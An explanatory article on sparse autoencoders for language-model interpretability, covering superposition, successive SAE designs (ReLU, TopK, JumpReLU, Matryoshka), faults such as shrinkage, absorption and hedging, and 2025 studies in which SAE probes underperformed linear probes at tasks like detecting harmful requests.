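# Do negative results on early sparse autoencoders apply to improved variants?

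## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what was it expected to do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a very large set, which researchers hope people can understand one at a time. SAEs became popular in 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its answers from its internal workings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone. Their practical value is disputed. Several studies in 2024 and 2025 found that simpler methods did better on practical tasks, but the design of SAEs has changed many times since 2023, so it matters which SAEs those studies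 tested.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a list of numbers called its activation vector, which later layers use to predict the next token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained some of the first sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia-70M, a small open model in which this vector has 512 entries (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023). SAEs usually work either on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, or on the neurons of an MLP, the feed-forward block inside a layer.

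Reading such a vector one neuron at a time, by looking for what makes each neuron active, mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that it is active. The residual stream is even harder to read this way, because the architecture gives its individual entries no special role.

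The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed it using very small networks. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly.

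When features overlap, one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, which researchers call interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The first adds 1 to it when present and the second subtracts 1, so +1 identifies the first feature and −1 the second. The value is ambiguous only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, which is also the value when neither is present. If each occurs independently on one token in a hundred, they coincide on one in ten thousand. A decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features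 become, so undoing superposition requires a nonlinear step.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could store two features at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features without superposition. Features also need not be single directions. Some have a more complicated geometry, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), although sparse methods can still pick up local structure in them. The word "feature" has no settled definition either. Elhage and colleagues considered three and tentatively favoured a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

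### The first-generation design

If superposition holds, finding a model's features is a case of an older mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. The task is to find a set of directions such that every activation vector is close to a weighted sum of just a few of them. Solving for the weights exactly is intractable in general, but an SAE approximates them with little computation. Bricken and colleagues saw some merit in using a weaker method, because a more powerful algorithm might find features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model's own simple layers cannot use.

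The SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a longer vector h:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

ReLU sets every negative number to zero and leaves the rest alone. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from h:

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Each latent consists of one entry of h, which is its activation on that token, and the matching column of W_D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a 512-neuron MLP layer, mostly into 4,096 latents but into 131,072 in their largest runs.

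Training adjusts the matrices W_E and W_D and the offsets b_E and b_D so as to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The squared error term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 norm ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in h, and penalizing it pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The loss uses the L1 norm as a substitute for the number of active latents, which is the quantity we want to limit, because that count changes in jumps and, unlike the L1 norm, has no useful gradient for training.

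That substitution makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how active its latents should be, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose an activation vector is exactly a times the direction of one latent, the direction has length one, and the offsets are zero. If the latent's activation is h, the loss is (a − h)² + λh. When a exceeds λ/2, the loss is smallest at h = a − λ/2, so the activation is too low by λ/2 even though the latent's direction is exactly right.

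Training could also lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making h tiny and the decoder columns huge. In 2023 researchers prevented this by fixing the length of the columns at one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) instead let the lengths vary, multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its column, and made other adjustments to training. Both versions count as first-generation SAEs because they combine ReLU with an L1 penalty. Anthropic still listed shrinkage among the things to improve.

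The language model stays frozen while the SAE is trained. Training uses no labels, and the loss has no term for how the model goes on to use its activations. The trained SAE provides a dictionary of directions and, for any token, a short list of active latents with their values. Because the latents are unlabelled, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and proposes a description, which may not hold up on new text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One latent in the largest SAE responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. About 65% of that SAE's latents were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

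Many papers call an SAE's components, or latents, "features". The term implies that each latent matches a feature of the model, but this has to be shown. A latent may match a feature, cover part of one, blend several, or match nothing that the model uses.

### Proxy metrics and downstream tasks

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to score an SAE against, so researchers use quantities they can compute. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A perfect copy scores 100%, and always guessing the average scores 0%. Templeton and colleagues reported an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 65% for all three of their SAEs. A related score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x. It is 0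 if the model does as badly as when zeros replace the activation, and 1 if its predictions are no worse than with x.

Lowering L0 worsens reconstruction. When Anthropic raised λ from 2 to 10 on a small four-layer model, L0 fell from about 82 to about 9, and the normalised reconstruction error rose from 0.10 to 0.25. A comparison of two SAEs therefore means little unless their L0 values are roughly equal, and much of the work on new designs has aimed to improve reconstruction at a given L0.

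These scores are proxy metrics that do not directly test usefulness. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *SAEBench* with an SAE of unlimited size, which could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector. It would have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction, but it would explain nothing because it would be a lookup table.

A downstream task is a more demanding test. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team defined it as a task that one can describe without reference to interpretability. Detecting harmful requests qualifies, unlike producing latents with tidy descriptions. The test also needs a baseline, a simpler method that the SAE must at least match to show that it adds something. An SAE that detects harmful requests 90% of the time falls short if a baseline reaches 99% with a fraction of the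 resources.

The standard baseline for detection is a linear probe. To train one, researchers collect activation vectors x from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. The probe can use every entry of x. The SAE counterpart is a sparse probe, a classifier that can use only k latents. One common method picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes and trains a small classifier on them. If this works well with k = 1, the SAE has isolated the property in a single latent, even though the SAE was trained without labels.

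Steering is the other common use. The experimenter changes the activations while the model runs, typically by adding a multiple of some direction, and observes how the output shifts. With an SAE, the direction is a latent's decoder column. The simplest baseline direction is the average activation on texts that have the wanted property minus the average on texts that lack it. Replacing x with an edited reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the resulting damage can be mistaken for an effect of the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend adding only the change in the chosen latent to the original x.

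### What researchers hoped for

Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition would let researchers monitor a network for a particular feature, change its behaviour predictably by turning features up or down, and show that it had used a given property of the input to produce a given answer. Templeton and colleagues identified latents related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and dangerous content as relevant to safety, but cautioned against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

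Much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was that they learn a dictionary without labels, so they might reveal properties that nobody was looking for. A linear probe finds only a property that someone has thought of and labelled beforehand. Once trained, the dictionary could also be reused for any number of questions. The most ambitious hope was that latents would correspond to a definitive set of concepts inside the model. Smith and colleagues doubted that such a set exists, but considered an imperfect decomposition well worth having if it helped with real problems. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to achieve these larger ambitions, they should already make something new possible, or at least come close to a good baseline.

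In March 2025 the DeepMind team reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. It said it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research for now but would keep SAEs as one tool among others.

### What a failure can count against

Suppose no latent or small group of latents in an SAE reliably identifies harmful requests, but a linear probe on the same activations does so easily. The probe's success shows that the information is in the activations, but not why the SAE failed to isolate it. The possible reasons vary widely in how broadly they would apply to other SAEs.

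The problem may be specific to that one trained SAE. Training an SAE requires choosing a layer, training text, dictionary size and λ. Latents specific to conversation may never have formed if the training text contained few conversations, and a dictionary that is too small may lack a latent for a rare property. In either case, another SAE of the same design, trained with better data or more latents, should work better.

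Alternatively, a failure may come from the SAE's design. For example, the L1 penalty causes shrinkage, so better training text will not remove it from any SAE that uses that penalty. A design failure is evidence against every SAE built the same way, but it is little evidence about SAEs with a different activation function or penalty.

The most far-reaching possibility is that sparse dictionaries are wrong for the purpose. All SAEs assume that activations can be broken down into a few directions from a fixed set, and that those directions are the units people need. If a model's representation of harmful intent is spread thinly over hundreds of directions, or has a shape that no single direction captures, no improvement to the encoder or the penalty will produce a short list of latents for it.

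A single bad result rarely shows whether the fault lies in one SAE, its design or the underlying idea. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that when a researcher searches an SAE for a grammatical distinction and doesn't find it, the cause could be the chosen representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoding procedure. Smith and colleagues likewise found it extremely hard to separate fundamental problems from fixable ones. If a fault persists when researchers change the data and the dictionary size, it is unlikely to be specific to one SAE. If it also persists when they change the design, it starts to count against the idea, though untried designs always leave some room for doubt.

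The best-known negative results came from JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, two designs that had already replaced the plain ReLU with an L1 penalty. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty therefore cannot explain these results.

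## What do TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders change?

Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers released at least eight SAE designs. All of them keep the encoder, the decoder and the squared reconstruction error. They differ in how they choose the active latents and in what the loss adds to the error. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give these release dates:

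| Release date | Design | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | ReLU | The original design, with an L1 penalty |
| 26 April 2024 | ReLU, retuned | L1 penalty weighted by the length of each decoder column |
| 1 May 2024 | Gated | Separates whether a latent is active from how strongly |
| 6 June 2024 | TopK | Keeps the k largest latents on each token, with no penalty |
| 19 July 2024 | JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each latent, with an L0 penalty |
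| 19 July 2024 | BatchTopK | Shares the TopK budget across a batch of tokens |
| 31 July 2024 | p-annealing | A penalty that moves during training from L1 towards a count of active latents |
| 19 December 2024 | Matryoshka | Nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct alone |

Some of these dates are earlier than the papers' publication dates. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* appeared in December 2024, and the full Matryoshka paper in March 2025.

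The five designs released from May to July 2024 were mainly intended to improve reconstruction accuracy at a given L0, and they did so largely by dealing with shrinkage. Matryoshka SAEs give up a little accuracy to fix absorption, a different fault that the earlier designs did not address.

### How shrinkage arises

In the earlier one-latent example, the L1 penalty lowers the activation by λ/2. Suppose the correct activation is a = 2 and λ = 0.4, so the loss is (2 − h)² + 0.4h. At the correct value h = 2, the error is zero and the penalty is 0.8. At h = 1.8, the error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.72, for a total of 0.76. This is the minimum, so training settles on 1.8.

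The activation drops by 0.2 whether the feature is strong or weak, so weak features lose a larger share of their activation. A feature with a = 0.5 drops to 0.3, and one below 0.2 drops to zero. A smaller λ would reduce the shrinkage but let more latents become active.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses a single latent to illustrate a related problem with ReLU. The encoder computes a value z, the pre-activation, and then applies ReLU to it. Because features overlap, z is often slightly positive even when the latent's feature is absent. Say z is 2 when the feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent. ReLU leaves the 0.3 unchanged, so the latent is active on tokens that lack the feature. Training can prevent this by lowering the encoder's offset by 0.3. But that also lowers the activation from 2 to 1.7 when the feature is present, because with a plain ReLU the same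 offset controls both whether the latent is active and how strongly.

Gated SAEs separated these two decisions in May 2024 but were still trained with an L1 penalty, which TopK and JumpReLU SAEs don't use.

### TopK and BatchTopK: a fixed budget

The TopK design comes from OpenAI, where Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, revived an idea from 2013. The encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

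h = TopK(W_E(x − b_D))

The decoder is the same as before, and the main loss is just the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

In the example above, the loss for the active latent is now (2 − h)², which is smallest at h = 2, so there is no shrinkage. L0 equals k by construction, and researchers no longer have to search for the λ that produces the L0 they want. (This k is a setting of the SAE and has nothing to do with the k of a sparse probe.)

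Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of dead latents, which are latents that stop activating. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs died. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4, only 7% were dead. These two measures are separate from the TopK rule, although "a TopK SAE" usually means an SAE that uses all three.

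Cutting off weak activations also seems to make latents easier to describe. Gao and colleagues automatically described each latent with short patterns of tokens. At similar L0, these descriptions captured more than 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision.

Even the 16-million-latent SAE left out a lot. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE's loss-recovered score was 98.2%, which looks far better only because 0% on that scale is the result of zeroing the residual stream, which ruins the model's predictions.

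TopK is also rigid, because it gives every token exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the token is. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens. Suppose k = 2 and the batch has two tokens, the first with largest pre-activations of 5, 4 and 3, and the second with 2, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 0.3 on the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. The average is still two per token, but BatchTopK keeps the activation of 3 instead of the much weaker 0.3.

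This makes a latent's activation depend on which other tokens are in the batch, which would be awkward when analysing a single sentence. After training, BatchTopK SAEs therefore switch to a fixed threshold θ. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* sets θ to the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. A latent is then active whenever its pre-activation exceeds θ, so in use a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all its latents.

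### JumpReLU: a learned threshold

JumpReLU SAEs, from Google DeepMind, give each latent its own threshold θ and learn it during training:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ = 0.5, the latent from the earlier example is silent at z = 0.3 and has its full activation of 2 at z = 2. The threshold removes the false positives without lowering the true ones. The loss then charges for the number of active latents directly:

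loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₀

Here ‖h‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in h, so each active latent adds λ to the loss whatever its size. In the running example, the loss while the latent is active is (2 − h)² + 0.4, which is again smallest at h = 2. The penalty now affects only whether the latent should be active. Leaving out a feature of strength a adds a² to the error, so in this simple case activating the latent lowers the loss when a² is greater than λ, which here means when a is above about 0.63.

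Since a count has no useful gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to find another way to train the threshold. If θ moves from 0.50 to 0.51, nothing changes on a given token unless its pre-activation happens to lie between those two values. The gradient on any single token is therefore zero. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly with θ, and its slope is

(I − λ) · p(θ)

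Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, I is the average increase in reconstruction error when a latent at the threshold switches off, and λ is the penalty this removes. The threshold rises while λ is greater than I and settles where the two are equal. Training estimates the slope from tokens whose pre-activations lie in a very narrow window around θ. The encoder and decoder weights get a gradient only from the reconstruction error, not from the penalty, as in a TopK SAE.

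In tests by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on reconstruction at the same L0, and it took less compute to train because it needs no sorting. Randomly chosen latents from the two designs were about equally interpretable in evaluations using human raters and language models.

Both designs, however, produced more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these tended to be harder to interpret. In a JumpReLU SAE with about 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06% were this frequent. But 0.06% would be nearly 80 latents, and 80 latents that are each active on at least 10% of tokens would contribute at least eight to the average L0.

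### DeepMind's frequency penalty

In the March 2025 post that reported the probing results, Smith and colleagues attribute these frequent latents to the L0 penalty. Averaged over a batch, the penalty equals λ times the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, where a latent's frequency f is the share of tokens on which it is active. The sum is the same whether one latent is active on half of all tokens or fifty latents are each active on 1%, so the penalty does not specifically discourage a very frequent latent that helps reconstruction.

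Their remedy adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. In symbols, the penalty becomes

λ Σ fᵢ(1 + fᵢ/f₀)

where f₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term starts to dominate. Take f₀ = 10% as an illustration. The fifty latents at 1% together now cost 0.55λ, against 0.5λ before. The single latent at 50% costs 3λ, six times as much as before. Rare latents therefore behave almost as they did under the plain L0 penalty, while very frequent ones become expensive.

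Smith and colleagues tested the change on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The very frequent latents largely disappeared, and the distribution of the others hardly changed. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the plain L0 penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the latents' scores. The usual average gives every latent equal weight, so a few dozen unreadable latents among 131,000 barely change it, even if they are active all the time. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most latents each respond to one specific pair of tokens and a small group of unreadable latents does the rest of the reconstruction, so the SAE would score very well but explain little. When they weighted each latent by how often it was active, the new penalty had a neutral to positive effect. This modest improvement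 came from changing one term in the loss of an existing design.

### Absorption, splitting and composition

All the designs so far try to use few latents per token, and counting latents more accurately does not make this a good goal. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that it causes problems when one feature implies another. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, so the feature "starts with S" is present whenever the feature "short" is. The paper calls the general feature the parent and the specific one the child.

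Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", with both of length one and at right angles. On the token "short" the activation vector is p + c. The SAE can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

| Latents active on "short" | Error | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for p and one for c | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One merged latent for p + c | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

The merged latent's direction is p + c scaled to length one, so its activation is √2, or about 1.41. It incurs a lower L1 penalty than separate latents for p and c, and also a lower L0 penalty in a JumpReLU SAE. TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty, but they limit the number of active latents, so merging two lets another latent activate and reduce the error. DeepMind's frequency penalty does not discourage merging either, since a general latent that does not activate on "short" has a lower frequency.

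The SAE still needs a "starts with S" latent for the other words that begin with S. The sparsest arrangement is therefore one latent that is active on every S word except "short", and another that is active on "short" and writes both the "short" and "starts with S" directions. This is called feature absorption. The general latent appears to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short", an exception nobody would predict from its description.

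Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing when the child was present, and the child's latent took on the parent's direction. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, so longer training would not remove it.

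They then found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One latent there detects tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", but a latent for that word does. The "short" latent's direction has a component along "starts with S" that is about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation on "short" is about five times as large, so its contribution is similar. Setting the "short" latent to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, zeroing the latent had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that the "short" latent had absorbed.

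Absorption is a serious fault for detection. A linear probe on the same activations classified "short" correctly, and no Gemma Scope SAE matched the linear probes at identifying first letters. The missed cases are also hard to notice, because a latent's description comes from passages where it is active, while absorption shows up only where it is inactive. The top examples for a deception latent could all look right even if it missed some cases of deception.

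Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Most were JumpReLU SAEs, and the rest were a few L1 and TopK SAEs on two other models. Absorption was more frequent in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0, so using a larger dictionary to capture missing rare features can make the latents for common features less reliable. Their metric probably undercounts absorption, since it counts a case only if the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

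Feature splitting also increases as dictionaries grow. A general latent in a small SAE becomes several specific ones in a larger SAE. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Splitting need not do harm, because anyone who wants the general feature can use both latents. But when a feature splits into many latents, a sparse probe that uses only one of them detects only a fraction of the cases.

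In feature composition, one latent represents a combination of features that do not imply each other, such as "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". The calculation is the same as for p + c, with one active latent instead of two.

### Matryoshka: nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, attack absorption through the reconstruction error. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, number the latents and divide the dictionary into nested prefixes. On Gemma 2 2B they used the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The encoder works as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and selects the active latents once, over the whole dictionary. The decoder then makes five reconstructions, each with only the active latents in one prefix, and the loss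 adds up their errors:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The loss also includes a small auxiliary term to discourage dead latents, as in TopK. Latents near the front take part in all five reconstructions, so training tends to put general features that help on many tokens there, and more specific features further back.

The earlier example of the token "short" shows the effect on absorption when the smaller prefix contains only the latent for "starts with S". If that latent is active, the prefix reconstructs p but not c, so its squared error is 1. With absorption, the latent is inactive and the prefix reconstructs nothing, so its squared error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. The full dictionary has zero error in both cases, so absorption adds 1 to the reconstruction loss. If each active latent added a penalty of 0.4, as in the JumpReLU example, absorption would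 reduce the penalty by only 0.4, and keeping the two latents separate would give the lower total loss.

The argument holds only if a boundary falls between the parent and the child. If both latents are among the first 2,048, every prefix contains both, and the training loss is again lower when they are merged. Bussmann and colleagues tried drawing new boundaries at random for each batch, which would sometimes separate any given pair, but fixed boundaries did slightly better on Gemma.

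Their experiments mostly support the idea. In a toy model with a tree of features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost exactly. On a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-word latent that still responded to "Lily". On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK.

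The drawbacks were fairly small. Explained variance at that L0 fell from 72% to 70%, and training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. The lower explained variance is a step backwards by the standard that guided the designs of mid-2024, which was reconstruction at a given L0. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective and is not a basic limit of SAEs. The low absorption rate supports that conclusion but is weaker evidence about other faults. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs will find the same useful latents.

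### Feature hedging

The calculation for "short" assumed that the latent in the prefix points exactly along p. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Feature Hedging* that training can push a narrow SAE's latents toward a different direction. When a dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature, each latent can reduce the reconstruction error by including a bit of other features that tend to occur with its own. They call this feature hedging.

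In one of their examples, a parent feature with direction p occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with its child, with direction c, on another 10%. The SAE has one latent, which uses the same direction in the encoder and decoder. If the latent points exactly along p, it reconstructs the parent-only tokens perfectly but has an error of 1 on tokens with both features, so the average error over all tokens is 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards c adds small errors on the parent-only tokens but greatly reduces the error on tokens with both, and the average falls to about 0.07. Training therefore ends with a direction close to p + 0.3c. A stronger sparsity penalty does not correct this, because the tilted latent is active on exactly the same tokens as one pointing along p.

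The mixture also depends on how the features are related. If the missing feature tends to occur without the tracked one, the latent acquires a negative component of that missing feature. If the two are positively correlated but neither implies the other, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent hedging. In the toy model, an SAE with enough latents for both correlated features learned them correctly. But when one feature implies the other, a wider SAE has the opposite problem, absorption.

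In real language models, Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They took a trained SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move away from the new latent's. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions, compared with an SAE that had the same extra training without new latents, and subtracted the value that random directions would give. On Gemma 2 2B, across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far stronger at 4,096 and below but did not reach zero at any width. In one case, adding a latent for CSS files in web pages removed a component from an older latent for the HTML attribute that links to such files.

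BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than L1 SAEs in these tests. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty may suppress hedging between positively correlated features, as it did in the toy model. If that is right, dropping the L1 penalty fixed shrinkage but made hedging somewhat worse.

The objection applies especially to Matryoshka SAEs, because each inner prefix is in effect a narrow SAE. The pressure that keeps the parent's latent active on "short" can also mix part of "short" into the latent's direction, which is hedging. Absorption puts a negative component of the child into the parent's encoder, which stops the parent's latent from activating on the child. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each prefix's error its own weight, so that the two effects could offset each other. In a toy model with one parent, three children and a single inner prefix, a weight of 0.25 on that prefix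 gave almost perfect latents. A much higher weight led to hedging, and a weight of zero led to absorption.

On Gemma 2 2B they gave each prefix about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several measures, including sparse probing. Higher weights did better on a test of removing spurious correlations, and they could not explain why. They do not expect such weights to remove both faults completely, because the weight that balances the two faults for one parent and its children may be wrong for another. They propose learning a separate weight for each latent, but had not tried it.

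## Which autoencoders did the negative results test?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues explained why DeepMind was moving away from SAE research. They cited their own experiment on detecting harmful requests and three parallel projects with negative results on a wider set of probing tasks, on steering, and on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). A fifth study, on separating related facts inside an older model, dates from September 2024. Four of the five studies mainly tested JumpReLU SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, and one of those four repeated part of its work with TopK SAEs. Only the September 2024 study relied much on first-generation SAEs, and it also included a TopK SAE.

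### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted a task on which SAEs might have an advantage. A linear probe can use every entry of the activation vector, so it may pick up accidental patterns in the training examples that don't hold in other data. They expected a sparse probe to do this less, because it would have to rely on a few latents that stood for relevant concepts such as danger or violence. Such an advantage should appear on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data that differ in kind from the training data.

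The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. It included harmful prompts with jailbreaks attached, which are texts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. It also included harmful-looking prompts turned into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the prompt contained. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set used other sources, new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the prompt in capital letters. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the OOD set 3,850.

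The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

A probe on a single Gemma Scope latent did much worse than the linear probe and could not fit the training set. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap on familiar data, and with about 20 the sparse probe fitted the training set and also did well on the validation data. But it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

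The limit on the number of latents was only part of the problem. Linear probes trained on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation vector also did worse than probes trained on the real activations. They lost less than 0.002 AUROC on familiar test data, but 0.048 on the OOD set, from 0.999 to 0.951. At 0.999, a probe misorders about one in a thousand pairs of positive and negative examples, compared with about one in twenty at 0.951.

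The baseline scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best have matched it. Smith and colleagues called the outcome disheartening, but said it would not have changed their plans by itself.

### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probing on a much wider range of properties. They assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. They repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a TopK SAE from Llama Scope, a public collection.

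Each probe used the activation vector at the last token of the text. The SAE probes were sparse probes with k = 16 and k = 128, fitted by logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to the latents of SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The five baselines, applied to the raw activations, were logistic regression, regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

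With so many SAE probes and datasets, some SAE probe will often beat the baselines by luck. If researchers pick the winner by its test score, SAEs will seem better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they trained all the probing methods, chose the one with the best validation score, and recorded only that method's test score. They did this once with the five baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores measures the benefit of having SAEs available.

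Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation. With SAEs in the quiver, the SAE probe is chosen because its validation score is higher. If it scores 0.92 on the test, adding SAEs raises the test score by 0.03. If it scores 0.87, its validation score was misleading, and adding SAEs lowers the test score by 0.02.

Under standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a probe with plenty of clean data has little need of the guidance that a dictionary of concepts might provide. They therefore made the tasks harder in four ways:

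| Condition | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | Quiver of arrows |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test texts in another language, for example, or with altered names | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

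The comparisons on noisy labels and shifted texts were head to head because the quiver needs validation data that resemble the test data. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. Logistic regression did better than SAEs overall on the eight datasets with shifted test data, in line with DeepMind's result on harmful requests.

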